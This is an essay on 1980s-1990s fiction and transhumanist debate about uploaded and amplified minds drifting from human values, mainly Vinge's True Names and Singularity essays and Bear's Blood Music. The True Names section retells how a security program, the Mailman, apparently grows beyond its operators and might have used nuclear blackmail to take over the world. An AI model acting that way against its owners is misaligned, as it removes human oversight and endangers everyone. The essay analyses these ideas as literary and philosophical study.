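# Fiction of the 1980s and 1990s about uploaded and posthuman minds drifting from human values

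## What are uploaded and posthuman minds, and which stories are at issue?

An uploaded mind is a human mind that runs as software on a computer. A posthuman mind descends from human minds but has gone beyond human limits. Neither exists, but both became familiar in the science fiction of the 1980s and 1990s, when Vernor Vinge, Greg Bear, Greg Egan and others published stories about people who turn into such minds and come to want things that people do not ordinarily want. At the same time, a small movement, the transhumanists, argued for using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Many of its members hoped to become uploads or posthumans themselves, and many read these stories. The fiction and the movement share the question of whether a mind that begins as human keeps human motives after it leaves the human brain or exceeds human limits.

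### The terms

An *upload* is a mind run as software, made by scanning or simulating a person's brain. If surgeons scanned a dying woman's brain, and a computer ran a model of it that woke with her memories, the model would be her upload. Krieger, Forste and colleagues described two ways this might work in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, written for newcomers to one transhumanist circle. Engineers would first need instruments fine enough to examine the brain's network of neurons. They would then model the network numerically, neuron by neuron if necessary, and let the model change itself as a living brain does when it learns and forms new connections between neurons. Alternatively, they could replace a living brain's neurons one by one with tiny computers, so that the person never lost consciousness and no duplicate was created.

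The same answers explain why the word is "upload" rather than "download." To download a file suggests moving it to a smaller machine, and Krieger and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would willingly move into less capable hardware. Even the movement's introductory material described uploads as having abilities that humans lack. Krieger and colleagues expected an uploaded mind to run hundreds or thousands of times faster than a brain. In a draft that he posted to an email list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) added that uploads could back themselves up and reproduce very quickly by copying themselves.

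*Intelligence amplification* means using machines or biology to make a human mind more capable, as opposed to building a new artificial mind. For example, an engineer might join her brain to a computer network and then be able to follow every vehicle in a city at once. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence in his best-known essay, *The coming technological Singularity* (1993). Two of them start from people. Connections between computers and their users might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman, and biologists might find ways to improve the natural intellect. Vinge remarked that people who speak of creating superhuman beings usually have an artificial intelligence project in mind.

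A *posthuman* is a being descended from humans, with abilities or a nature beyond the human range. A man who had stopped ageing and, after three centuries of enhancements, could learn a language in a minute would qualify. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, another draft for the email list, described posthumans as having a greatly expanded intellect and memory, an indefinite lifespan, and the ability to choose their own mental states and emotions.

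That last ability, *self-editing*, lets a mind deliberately change its own desires, moods or beliefs by direct technical means. For example, an upload might delete its jealousy before meeting an old rival. Ordinary people also work on their characters through habit, argument or medicine, but slowly and with uncertain results. Transhumanists wanted a more reliable method. According to Bostrom (2003), many of them wished to control their own desires and moods and to stop feeling hateful or irritated about petty things.

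*Value drift* is a gradual change in what a mind wants, to a point its earlier self might not have accepted. For example, a mother might upload herself to watch over her children, reduce her need for company a little every decade, and after two centuries no longer care whether her descendants live.

Values can drift without self-editing. In *If Uploads Come First*, published in the movement's magazine, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that fast and cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Uploads whose values led them to make more copies would become more numerous, and most uploads would end up valuing life even when it was hard or short. The mix of values in the population would change even if no individual's values did.

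### The inheritance argument

The stories challenge the assumption that copying or amplifying a mind preserves what it starts with. An uploaded or amplified person starts as a human mind with human wants, more or less by definition, so anyone who accepts this assumption has a natural reason to expect the resulting mind to want what humans want.

Extropian writers had grounds for the second premise. Krieger and colleagues wrote that memory, identity, belief and desire are all encoded in the synaptic connections between neurons, so a model that reproduced those connections should have the same personality as the original. Bostrom was more guarded, writing that if you think your essence is information, including your values and emotions, you might regard your identity as surviving the transfer. Neither text covers what an upload would want a century later, so the inheritance argument is a reconstruction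 from their claims.

The weak point is the word "preserves". A perfect copy has the original's wants when it starts running. What it will want after ten years as software depends on what happens to it in those years and how it changes itself, however good the scan was. Krieger and colleagues themselves looked forward to uploads expanding their thinking after the transfer, because software is easy to modify. Amplification raises the same difficulty without copying, since an amplified person may start with all her old desires and then use her far greater powers of reasoning to argue herself out of some of them.

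Members of the movement openly disagreed about this. *Re: Uploads and betrayal* (Hanson, 1999) reproduces part of an exchange between two of them. Harvey Newstrom expected a future that was faster and grander but "basically the same", with politics, crime and debates. Ken Clements replied that human nature had changed very slowly over the last 50,000 years, and that people were about to get the tools to "reach inside ourselves and change anything". Newstrom's expectation fits the inheritance argument well. If Clements was right, premise two fails as soon as someone uses those tools to change a desire that matters.

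Some people wanted to change themselves. In *The Extropian Principles*, the Extropian movement's statement of its values, More (1998) wrote that evolution had left people with animal urges towards hostility, fear and domination, and that Extropians tried to rise above these urges and chose their values reflectively. An exact upload of someone with these views would also want to change, so faithful copying would preserve the motive that leads the mind away from where it started. More might not have counted this as a loss, since a person who changes by reflection has chosen the result. Whether that reply is good enough depends a great deal on how the person chooses, which a novelist can show in detail.

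### The Extropians

The Extropians were the transhumanist circle around Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California and whose doctoral research dealt partly with personal identity. Their word "extropy" meant the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, and stood for intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to grow. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) told readers of the Extropians' email list that the group sought to use technology to overcome biological, psychological and cultural limits on what people can achieve. Most of them were also libertarians.

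The magazine *Extropy* first appeared in August or September 1988 with a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical essay by a computer scientist who knew several members of the group. An email list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The magazine moved to the web in 1997, by which time it had several thousand subscribers, on Goertzel's account. The organised core was much smaller. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the list. McClellan found the group faintly absurd, but also noticed that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

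Science fiction was connected with extropianism from the start. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, the novelist Diane Duane used the word "extropy" for a possible transhuman destiny in a 1983 *Star Trek* novel, five years before More's magazine appeared. More told McClellan that he discovered science fiction in his teens, together with anarchism, free-market economics and life extension, and that all of them seemed to him to be about overcoming limits. Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* lists two articles in the magazine by Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction novelist.

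Taste and biography explain some of this, but the subject itself explains more. The Extropians wanted to think about conditions that nobody had experienced and that laboratories had no examples of. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student, made a similar point on his reading page, Transhuman Page's *Transhumanist Reading*, where he wrote that science fiction matters to transhumanism because it takes up questions that science raises about the possibilities and limits of technological advance. But Bostrom reported that most transhumanists thought it impossible to imagine fully what posthumans would do, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge on the email list whether humans could understand posthumans at all. A fiction writer at least had to choose one particular mind with particular wants, and readers could then argue about whether they believed in it.

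The reading lists show which stories counted. *Extropian Principles reading list* (More, 1997), a draft of a new list for his Principles, included a fiction section with Vinge's *True Names*, Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix*, and Egan's *Quarantine* and *Axiomatic*. More promised that the final list would include only books he had read. The final version, from 1998, added Egan's *Permutation City*. More warned that the listed books did not necessarily agree fully with the Principles. Bear's *Blood Music* and Egan's *Diaspora* are on neither of More's lists, though Sandberg's page pointed readers to both. A list can show that a book was in circulation, and in More's case that he had read it, but not what anyone took from it.

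### The works

The main works appeared over sixteen years. The table shows when each was first published and how its human minds become something else.

| Year | Work | Author | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | *True Names* | Vernor Vinge | Intelligence amplification: people linked to a computer network by electrodes draw its processing power into their own thinking |
| 1985 | *Blood Music* | Greg Bear | Biology: a researcher injects himself with noocytes, intelligent cells that he has made from his own white blood cells |
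| 1985 | *Schismatrix* | Bruce Sterling | Rival factions remake people, one by genetic engineering and mental training, the other by prostheses and software |
| 1990 | "Axiomatic" | Greg Egan | Self-editing: a customer buys a brain implant that changes what he believes |
| 1992 | *Quarantine* | Greg Egan | Editing by others: an organisation puts an implant into a man's brain to make him loyal |
| 1994 | *Permutation City* | Greg Egan | Uploading: computers run scanned people as Copies, Egan's word for uploads, and Copies can alter themselves |
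| 1997 | "Reasons to Be Cheerful" | Greg Egan | Self-editing: a prosthesis in a damaged brain lets a man set what gives him pleasure |
| 1997 | *Diaspora* | Greg Egan | Software minds, descended from uploads, can install programs that change what they value |

*Blood Music* began as a shorter story of the same name, published in 1983. Egan later used "Axiomatic" as the title of the story collection on More's list.

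These eight stories describe different kinds of change. In "Axiomatic", "Reasons to Be Cheerful" and much of *Permutation City*, someone deliberately changes his own mind, so the reader can ask whether he chose well and who was left to judge the result. Vinge's characters in *True Names* gain power without setting out to rewrite their desires, and the question is whether power alone alters what they care about. In Bear's *Blood Music*, people merge with other minds, and it becomes hard to say whose motives are supposed to have survived. The hero of *Quarantine* does not choose his new loyalty. Evidence that self-editing is dangerous would therefore have little bearing on Vinge's case, and a person who trusted himself with great power might still have good reason to refuse the merger in *Blood Music*. Even the first premise of the inheritance argument fits *Diaspora* poorly, because some of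 its characters began as software and are human only by ancestry, never having had a human body or brain.

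## Do human motives survive great power in Vinge's True Names, and what did Vinge think later?

In *True Names*, two people gain control of nearly every connected computer on Earth and then hand it back, so on its face the story supports the inheritance argument. Vinge wrote it in 1979, according to *True Names...And Other Dangers* (Leggiere, 1998), a web page about the collection that reprinted it. The story was published in 1981. By 1993 Vinge was much less confident about amplified humans, and the reasons he gave drew little on the story.

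### How Mr. Slippery and Erythrina gain their powers

Roger Pollack writes interactive novels in northern California. As Mr. Slippery, he also belongs to the Coven, a group of hackers who call themselves warlocks and meet in the Other Plane, an imagined landscape of swamps and castles that represents the world's data networks. He enters it through five electrodes on his scalp. The link carries only about 50,000 baud, less than a flat video channel, and he imagines the cold air and wet boots from sparse cues, much as a reader imagines a scene from a few dozen words. Warlocks hide their legal identities, their "true names", because anyone who learns one can control its owner.

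Federal agents learn Pollack's true name. They threaten him with prison, or with losing his licence to use a computer, unless he helps them find the Mailman. The Mailman is a newcomer who has been secretly rewriting government software and who talks to the Coven only through a teleprinter, with delays of an hour to a week. Pollack joins forces with Erythrina, perhaps the ablest warlock in the Coven, who suspects that the Mailman is learning members' true names and killing them. The agents give the pair access to federal data systems.

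They then gain power in steps, each for a practical reason. Mr. Slippery is searching years of space transmissions, which would take several hours, when he notices that he can seize other people's processors. After checking that he will not disturb air traffic control or hospital life support, he takes the computing resources of several hundred users. Erythrina does something similar, and they finish the search in three minutes. They have found nothing, so they decide to "pig it", and within seconds they are the biggest users in North America.

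At this point he fears that the amplification will kill him. Ten million telephone calls and the continent's whole video output pour into his mind at once. Erythrina tells him to use everything he controls, and he realises that the captured computers can sort the data for him, as parts of the brain sort input from the senses. He spreads his consciousness across them. When the Mailman's trail leads out of the civilian networks, the pair take over computers in Europe and Asia and break into the American military's systems.

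### What the amplified mind perceives

Mr. Slippery now notices every cheque that anyone cashes and every aircraft in flight. Later he can feel the warmth of ocean currents and see the Earth's hydrogen glow in the ultraviolet. Vinge describes Mr. Slippery's former self as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". A few pages later, Vinge also compares the federal agents who want him dead to insects, buzzing in a distant corner of his attention, and soon after to puppies that he must stop without hurting.

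These comparisons show that his view of people changes within minutes, but his conduct changes much less. When the agents send helicopter gunships to kill him at home, he alters their orders so that the gunships fire into an empty stretch of the Pacific. It is easy for him to be gentle, because the gunships are hardly a threat to him any more. When ground troops arrive under orders to ignore outside instructions, he leads them in circles with false maps and reflects that he will eventually need "a more permanent solution". He surrenders before he has to find one, so Vinge never makes him choose between a soldier's life and his own.

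Mr. Slippery's restraint does not make him harmless. He and Erythrina battle for the world's processors against an opponent who looks like DON.MAC, a former Coven member. Nearly a billion people stare at blank screens, and thousands of aircraft circle over airports with limited fuel. The opponent sets off three nuclear warheads in their silos to make a point. An economic depression follows. Mr. Slippery and Erythrina did not want any of this, but they chose to fight with machines that everyone else was using.

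### Why they give it up

Their enemy, DON.MAC, is the first to argue for keeping control. He tells Mr. Slippery and Erythrina that all three are now gods and can rule if they stop fighting each other. He adds that Mr. Slippery would be mad to go back, because the government knows Pollack's name and where his body is, and cannot risk letting such a dangerous man live. Mr. Slippery finds the reasoning chilling and sound. The pair destroy DON.MAC anyway, but then Erythrina herself says "we could rule" in a hushed and frightened voice.

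Mr. Slippery objects that many people would have to die, because the two of them would need nuclear blackmail to hold off the armed forces that are still independent. Erythrina has already run simulations, in which they have to destroy four cities, perhaps six, and more if any command centres were hidden from them. They would then need a human secret police to deal with people who worked outside the networks. She concludes that they would end up worse than the government, and tells him that neither of them can do it.

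Several ordinary human motives survive in this exchange. Both characters are horrified by mass killing and dislike the state, and she treats becoming a worse state as a defeat. But their argument is about the harm a takeover would do. Nothing either of them says at that moment would rule out a takeover if her simulations had shown it to be bloodless. Mr. Slippery had earlier objected to the Mailman on principle, because the Mailman would replace all the governments' small megalomaniacs with one big one, but he does not repeat the objection when he is the one who could take over.

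Less attractive motives survive too. As they give up their powers, Mr. Slippery notices that Erythrina is lagging behind, and it occurs to him that one person could rule as easily as two. He panics and tries to regain his powers, but he is already too weak. Erythrina then gives up hers as well. Her trustworthiness protects the world here, since his own first impulse was to get his weapons back. The government draws a similar lesson. It keeps both of them alive in its service and bans them from meeting in the Other Plane, so that it can use either one against the other.

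Pollack and Erythrina keep their motives, but they have to give up most of their minds to return to ordinary life. Virginia, the agent in charge, has always believed that power corrupts individuals, and she cannot understand what they did. Pollack feels like a husk of what he was, not a hero, and tries to imagine things he can barely remember. The website SciFi Mind likewise describes the two as feeling permanently changed.

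### What the Mailman was, and what Erythrina does with it

Ten weeks later another warlock tells Mr. Slippery that something like the Mailman is still at work, and that its style reminds him of Erythrina. Pollack hides this from the agents and travels to her home in Providence with a pistol. Erythrina, the tall red-haired witch, turns out to be Debby Charteris, an old woman who began her career as a keypunch operator. She has had one stroke and expects more.

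She has worked out that the Mailman was never a person. About ten years earlier, a National Security Agency team had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small core program, or kernel, that would live inside larger systems and grow in power and awareness whatever their operators did. Managers cancelled the project, partly because they saw the parallel with Frankenstein, but someone left a copy behind. The program replied slowly because it needed hours of computing for a few seconds of self-awareness, and it had been self-aware for only fifteen or twenty hours in its whole existence. DON.MAC, which took part in the battle, was one of its faster tools.

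In her account, the Mailman was only doing its job of protecting the system from everyone, including its owners. She suspects it would eventually have used nuclear blackmail to bring the rest of the world under control, a method she and Mr. Slippery had considered and rejected. Vinge gives the same opportunity to a mind built from scratch and to two amplified humans, and only the humans hold back. This is the story's best support for the inheritance argument, although it rests on her guess about what the Mailman would have done.

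Then she tells Pollack why she lagged behind. In those last minutes she had found a way to adapt the kernel to accept any personality. She transfers a little more of herself into it every time she visits the Other Plane, and she expects to live on there after her body dies, running as slowly as the Mailman did until she can design faster processors. This would be close to an upload, although she transfers herself gradually and nobody scans her brain. Vinge does not explain how the transfer works, or how she could tell that her wants had transferred along with her memories.

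So Pollack surrendered everything, while Erythrina gave up control of the world but kept the means to become something like the Mailman. She told nobody for ten weeks, admits she has just lied to Pollack, and is feeding false conversation to the agents listening to them. Her motives are still easy to recognise. She is old, her mind wanders, she does not want to die, and she wants a friend to know. She says Pollack could probably still stop her, but he thinks of the guardian angel she will become and smiles.

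### Why the motives hold in the story

Pollack credits Erythrina's character. He reflects that every race must pass through a few years or decades when its future depends on the goodwill of one or two people, and he thanks God that it was her. He doesn't claim that amplified humans generally stay decent. Wiley J. Bastard, another member of the Coven, was ready to do almost anything for the Mailman in return for a country of his own. Erythrina thought that Robin Hood, perhaps the Coven's most competent member, cared only about immediate gratification. In her place, either man might have become a tyrant with human motives. The story fits the view that power lets people act on the character they already have, and in it the world's safety depends on who happens to gain that power.

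Their circumstances also make their motives less likely to change. The pair have held their greatest powers for only about a thousand seconds when DON.MAC makes his offer, and they keep them for some minutes after that. The time feels longer to them, and Mr. Slippery experiences a two-second wait as an eon, but values normally take more than an afternoon to drift. Both also still have bodies. When Mr. Slippery is losing the battle and his wider senses fade, he feels his body "straining with animal fear" in its house in California. His fear, loyalty and revulsion at killing presumably still come from the same brain, with vast perception and calculation added around it, although Vinge never puts it that way.

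Nobody in *True Names* edits their own drives. The closest thing is a program Erythrina wrote to cope with old age. It keeps a backup of her last thirty seconds of thought, and when her attention wanders, it pulls her back and reloads her short-term memory. In bad moments it fills in for her for a few seconds. The program changes how well she can pursue what she wants, but not what she wants. In the kernel she will be software, without a brain or hormones, and Pollack imagines her lasting for millennia. He can vouch for the woman he knows, but the story ends before anyone finds out whether he could still vouch for her after the change.

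### The 1993 essay: a kernel based on fang and talon

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* as his first published piece on the Singularity, his name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes our models of the future useless. *True Names* came out before that piece. Leggiere quotes a remark from the 1987 collection in which Vinge says he had tried to extrapolate technology straightforwardly and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought writers hit this problem whenever they considered intelligences greater than our own.

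In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge still had hopes for intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably an easier way to create superhuman minds than pure artificial intelligence, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Many of his proposals were modest, such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, but others were stranger, such as giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

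Vinge had hoped that the discussion would turn up some clearly safer approaches, since amplification at least lets people take part in what is coming. In the end, he was sure only that his proposals deserved consideration and might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have left people regarding competition as deadly, even in a modern world where losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He thought a creature built from scratch might possibly be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

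The essay nearly reverses *True Names*. It treats the human kernel as the dangerous part, whereas in the story a mind built from scratch sets out to take over the world, and the human who moves into its kernel becomes a protector.

Vinge's argument is short, and he is right to hedge it. A mind built from scratch must still get its aims from somewhere, and the Mailman got its aims from a security agency. Elsewhere in *The Coming Technological Singularity* he argues that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so competition between humans would favour the more dangerous models. Human aggression can therefore get into a machine through the people who order it. Vinge also thought humans could go extinct after the Singularity, however it came about, so he was far from recommending artificial minds as safe. The evolutionary argument also covers only part of what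 people inherit, since whatever made Erythrina unable to burn six cities presumably evolved too.

Even so, the point seriously weakens the inheritance argument as a source of comfort. Suppose an amplified executive keeps every motive he had as a young man, including the need to crush rivals. His values have not drifted, and his rivals now face a superhuman opponent. An Extropian might reply that such a man could remove the urge, as Max More wanted people to rise above their animal hostility, but the Extropian would then be relying on a change in the man's motives to make him safe.

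Vinge returned to evolution three years later in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996), an essay for a British science fiction convention. It opens with the remark that the notion of evolution "has frightening undertones". The convention's theme was evolution, so his choice of subject need not mean that his earlier worry had grown.

### The mind that outgrows its owner

In the same essay, Vinge also worried about motives that would not last. He distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a mind of greater capacity. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of doggy living. He thought a weakly superhuman mind running a million times faster than a person would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed is more than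 50,000 years of experience.

Vinge then imagined the best outcome he could ask for, in which humans would become their own successors and "our knowledge of our roots" would temper whatever injustice occurred. This is a version of the inheritance argument, offered as a hope, and he immediately saw a problem with it. He argued that a mind that stays at the same capacity cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it looks more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live indefinitely, it has to grow. Once it has become great enough and looks back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

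Vinge did not answer directly. He granted that the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more. But a mind may contain its earlier self completely and still not care about it, or about the people that self loved. In *True Names* (1981), Mr. Slippery already felt some of this after only a few seconds of amplification, when his old self seemed like an insect to him.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* also describes a less gradual way to lose the original person. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at rates far beyond speech, so that pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thought the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with thin connections between them. He still believed that some notions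 of ethics would apply, and mentioned a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered from the mathematician I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He wrote that much of what people value "need never be lost", and gave knowledge, memory and thought as examples, but did not include affection.

The fear of fang and talon and the fear of lost fellow-feeling make opposite assumptions about motives, though they are easy to confuse because both end with unamplified people at the mercy of something powerful. Fang and talon are dangerous if the inheritance argument is right and amplified people go on wanting what they wanted before, while fellow-feeling disappears only if the argument is wrong. The remedies also conflict. To guard against inherited ferocity, you might choose carefully whom to amplify, or change their drives beforehand. To preserve fellow-feeling,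 you would want to hold some of their drives fixed while everything else grew, and Vinge did not know how to do that.

A single mind could have both problems, either one after the other or together, if it kept its rivalry but lost its affection. Erythrina's good character partly answers the worry about ferocity. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about outgrowing human motives, because the affection that makes her safe is among the things she might outgrow.

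### What Vinge cites fiction for

The essay's reference list includes a good deal of science fiction, so readers can check how much of his doubt about amplified people Vinge attributed to stories.

| Work | What Vinge cites it for |
|---|---|
| Greg Bear, "Blood Music" (1983; novel 1985) | Major changes that happen in a matter of hours; also one of four works he cites for the spreading recognition of the coming cataclysm |
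| Michael Swanwick, *Vacuum Flowers* (1986–87) | The waking of the Internet together with all mankind, seen as a nightmare |
| Larry Niven, "The Ethics of Madness" (1967) | The most chilling picture he had seen of an immortal mind that does not grow and becomes a tape loop |
| Vernor Vinge, *True Names* (1981) | A human-equivalent artificial mind on weak hardware, which would be literally slow |
| Poul Anderson, "Kings Who Die" (1962), and Vinge, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) | Direct connections between brains and computers |
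| Frank Herbert, *Dune* (1960s) | Laws against building machines like the human mind |
| Olaf Stapledon, *The Starmaker* | A time when writers could set such fantasies millions of years ahead |

Vinge cites Bear's story, about people whose own cells become intelligent, to make a point about speed rather than about what they come to want. He mentions *True Names* only in connection with the Mailman's slowness, a possibility he calls far-fetched. He doesn't mention Erythrina, although he was discussing whether amplification was safe and she was an example of an amplified human who had behaved well. Perhaps he did not think his own fiction could count as evidence.

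Niven's and Swanwick's stories come closest to the subject of motives. Vinge uses both as vivid pictures of outcomes he also describes in his own words. Niven's tape loop bears on why a mind would have to grow, and Swanwick's nightmare on whether people would want to join a collective one. Vinge appeals to evolution to explain fang and talon, and cites no story for that or for the question about fellow-feeling. His remark about the abyss suggests that he may have learned to think about such minds by writing fiction about them. But the essay doesn't support the idea that other people's stories made him stop trusting amplified humans.

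### The reply of 1998

In September 1998 Vinge answered members of the Extropians' email list in the debate about the Singularity that Finney and colleagues conducted. On 16 September he wrote that uploading has a special virtue because it sidesteps most people's arguments that superhuman minds are impossible. But in its most conservative form it would yield only weak superhumanity. The uploads would run faster without their minds becoming much greater, and even if immortal they would stay within the limits of "the original blueprint". Such an upload might well keep its human motives, but by Vinge's 1993 reasoning it would also eventually repeat itself like a tape loop.

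Mike Lorrey, a member of the list, had suggested that the Singularity was a horizon. As people became more intelligent, they would see further, the horizon would recede, and they would still consider themselves human at every stage. Vinge agreed on 19 September that someone who became greater than human would see it this way, and he liked the implication that change is continuous. But he thought that a horizon implies a traveller who remains the same person throughout, and that this persistence of identity becomes a problem when change is large or fast enough.

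Vinge compared the change to a fertilised egg, or a four-cell embryo, growing into a child. Someone could argue that the embryo has simply been enhanced, and the child certainly encompasses it, but the change seemed to him too large for the picture of a moving horizon. He also considered distributed computer systems in which some component processes might one day have human power or more. He expected "weird things" to happen there to the notion of a persistent self, and found it hard to see the process as "us" just moving along to better things.

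The comparison with an embryo is about identity and applies only partly to motives. A four-cell embryo wants nothing, so it has no values for the child to abandon. An adult who changes that much has a great deal to lose, including her reasons for agreeing to the change. The comparison also fits poorly with *True Names*, where the old woman in Providence assures Pollack that the thing growing in the network is "truly me". By 1998 Vinge could have granted that the later mind would encompass her and still doubted that she would be the one living in it.

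## What becomes of the people absorbed in Blood Music?

Greg Bear's *Blood Music* describes people whose minds change without their asking. Cells descended from one man's white blood cells become intelligent, rebuild him from the inside, and then absorb nearly everyone in North America. Bear published it as a story in *Analog* in June 1983 and expanded it into a novel in 1985. In the novel, some of the absorbed people come back and describe their new life with enthusiasm, and readers disagree about whether that makes the ending happy.

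### How the cells learn and spread

In the opening chapters of Bear's *Blood Music* (2014 edition), Vergil Ulam works at Genetron, a Californian company developing medical biochips. For two years he has also been working secretly on "biologics", living cells that act as independent computers. He rewrites stretches of noncoding DNA and adds genes from viruses and bacteria. His early experiments used *E. coli*. Each bacterium has the potential intellect of a mouse, and the colonies have grown into patterns like aerial maps of Paris, divided by lines into sections. Vergil suspects that the colonies have become simple societies.

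Vergil has since moved on to lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. They learn by adding new segments to their altered DNA, and Vergil thinks they could share what they learn in three ways. A cell could make proteins that other cells read, release RNA (the working copy of DNA's instructions) for them to absorb, or cut out a piece of its DNA and pass it along. Real bacteria do exchange pieces of DNA. But when Vergil goes over this in the laboratory, he skips the hardest step, how a cell would turn an experience into a useful new stretch of DNA.

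Vergil's boss discovers the project and gives him two hours to destroy it. Vergil burns the bacteria, which he thinks of as his children, but cannot bring himself to kill the lymphocytes. According to Hawley's *Blood Music by Greg Bear* (2019), Genetron then fires Vergil, who injects himself with the cells on his way out, hoping to recover them from his blood in another laboratory. After two weeks he still has no laboratory and knows it is too late to remove them.

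Vergil starts the novel near-sighted and overweight, with high blood pressure and a bad back, so he might well have welcomed the first changes. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles describes the cells correcting his vision, rebuilding his spine and altering his metabolism. Within days they cross from his blood into his brain and realise that Vergil is not the whole universe. They then leak out through his skin. A handshake is enough to pass them on, and people across North America dissolve into brown sheets of tissue that drape over the landscape. In the end the intelligent cells, now called noocytes, form what Kirkus Reviews described in 1985 as a super-organism that takes in plants, animals and even buildings.

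### From the story to the novel

Edward Milligan, a doctor and an old friend of Vergil's, narrates the 1983 story. He begins with the principle that the constant deaths of vast numbers of microbes do not matter. Branwyn (1998), in *Blood Music*, reproduces the novel's wording, in which a hundred trillion such deaths would not begin to matter as much as one human death, because microbes perceive little and do not suffer. This principle does not apply to Vergil's cells once each of them can think like a person. The same reasoning then counts against Vergil, who is now one life among trillions in his own body.

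The blog From the Heart of Europe recounts the story in *"Blood Music", by Greg Bear; Startide Rising, by David Brin*. Edward Milligan kills Vergil to stop the cells, but he has already caught them and given them to his wife, Gail. At the end the cells completely control the couple's bodies and are spreading to the rest of the world, while Edward and Gail come to terms with a new kind of existence. The reviewer found the moral ambiguous because any new possibilities come only through "an awful compromise" with what used to be parts of our own bodies.

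That ending falls less than halfway through the novel, as Thomcat (2025) pointed out in a reader's review, also titled *Blood Music*. In the rest of the book, Bear follows people into the world of the cells, and they report that it is wonderful. What looks like a catastrophe in the story becomes, in the novel, the painful first half of something that might be good. Whether it is good depends largely on whether those reports are reliable.

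### What the noocytes tell Michael Bernard

The best witness is Michael Bernard, an expert on artificial intelligence and the brain who has consulted for Genetron. When he realises he is carrying the noocytes, he flies to Germany and shuts himself in an isolation laboratory. The noocytes could transform him there, but the resulting cells could not join any other colony, so they leave him human for now and talk to him inside his head.

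"You already are one of us," the cells tell Bernard in the exchange that Hayles quotes. They have encoded parts of him into many "teams for processing", and they offer to encode his personality as well, to "complete the loop". They are already using those parts before he has agreed to anything, and the parts are useful to them without the rest of him.

Bernard tells the intelligent cells inside him that he is afraid they will steal his soul. They answer that his soul is already encoded. This is reassuring if a soul is a pattern of information, because nothing will be lost in the transfer. But it is no comfort to someone who fears theft, because it means the cells already have a complete copy. They don't say who will control that copy or what they will use it for.

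Bernard eventually lets the noocytes transform him. As he shrinks to the scale of cells, he can taste the presence of the cells that make up his new self, and of others around him. The noocytes address him as the cluster "chosen to re-integrate with BERNARD". He replies that he *is* Bernard, and they tell him, "There are many BERNARD." The word "chosen" suggests that someone, presumably not Bernard, selected this cluster from among the others.

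### What survives

The absorbed people's memories survive well. Bernard meets a reconstruction of Vergil inside what the noocytes call the Thought Universe and can talk with him about what has happened. Suzy McKenzie, a young woman in Brooklyn, receives visits from family members the cells have absorbed. According to Hawley, Bernard comes to see that nobody really dies in the Thought Universe, because people are endlessly replicated within the cells.

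Personality seems to survive too. The reconstructed Vergil is delighted that he can learn anything, think about anything, and be whatever he wishes. This is a believable paradise for Vergil, who in life wanted to understand nature and cared little about the consequences. Suzy has an intellectual disability and has felt alone for most of her life, and her relatives assure her that she has nothing to lose but her loneliness. Each is promised what they wanted most. Perhaps human wants survive the change and the noocytes can finally satisfy them, but a skilled recruiter would make the same offers even if that were false.

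The witnesses are also suspect, because Suzy and Bernard can question absorbed people only through something the noocytes have made. The noocytes build Suzy's relatives with great effort and can sustain them only briefly, and a cluster of noocytes produces the image of Vergil for Bernard. The reader has slightly better evidence, because Bear narrates part of Bernard's transformation from the inside. The passage Hayles quotes is good evidence that someone is still there to have experiences, but it describes only sensation, so the reader can't tell from it whether Bernard still cares about the same people and projects.

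The people absorbed clearly lose their uniqueness. Bear prepares the reader for this with twin brothers, one of whom tells the other, "Hell, you are me, brother." When Suzy's turn comes, her reflection, a copy made by the cells, steps out of a mirror and takes her hand so that she will not be alone during the change. Hayles reads these scenes as hints that losing a unique identity may be no real loss. The scenes are gentle and make copying look like companionship. But if the many copies of Bernard came to want different things, there would no longer be a single answer to what Bernard wants.

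### The power to refuse

Hawley reports that various people resist the transformation and that the cells respect their decision. Campbell (2002), in a review on his own website, also says the noocytes respect the wishes of those who do not want to change. Hayles's details make this respect look less impressive. Suzy stays human for most of the book because of an unusual blood chemistry the cells have not worked out. The cells spare Bernard because transforming him in a sealed room would gain them nothing, and they keep warning him that they can hold off for only so long. The noocytes hold long, courteous discussions with these two, but most of North America dissolved in a very short time, apparently without any such discussion.

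Suzy and Bernard both eventually agree to be absorbed. By then, Suzy's alternative is to live almost alone on an empty continent, and Bernard's is to spend the rest of his life in isolation. Their consent has some value, but the noocytes have already removed most of their other options.

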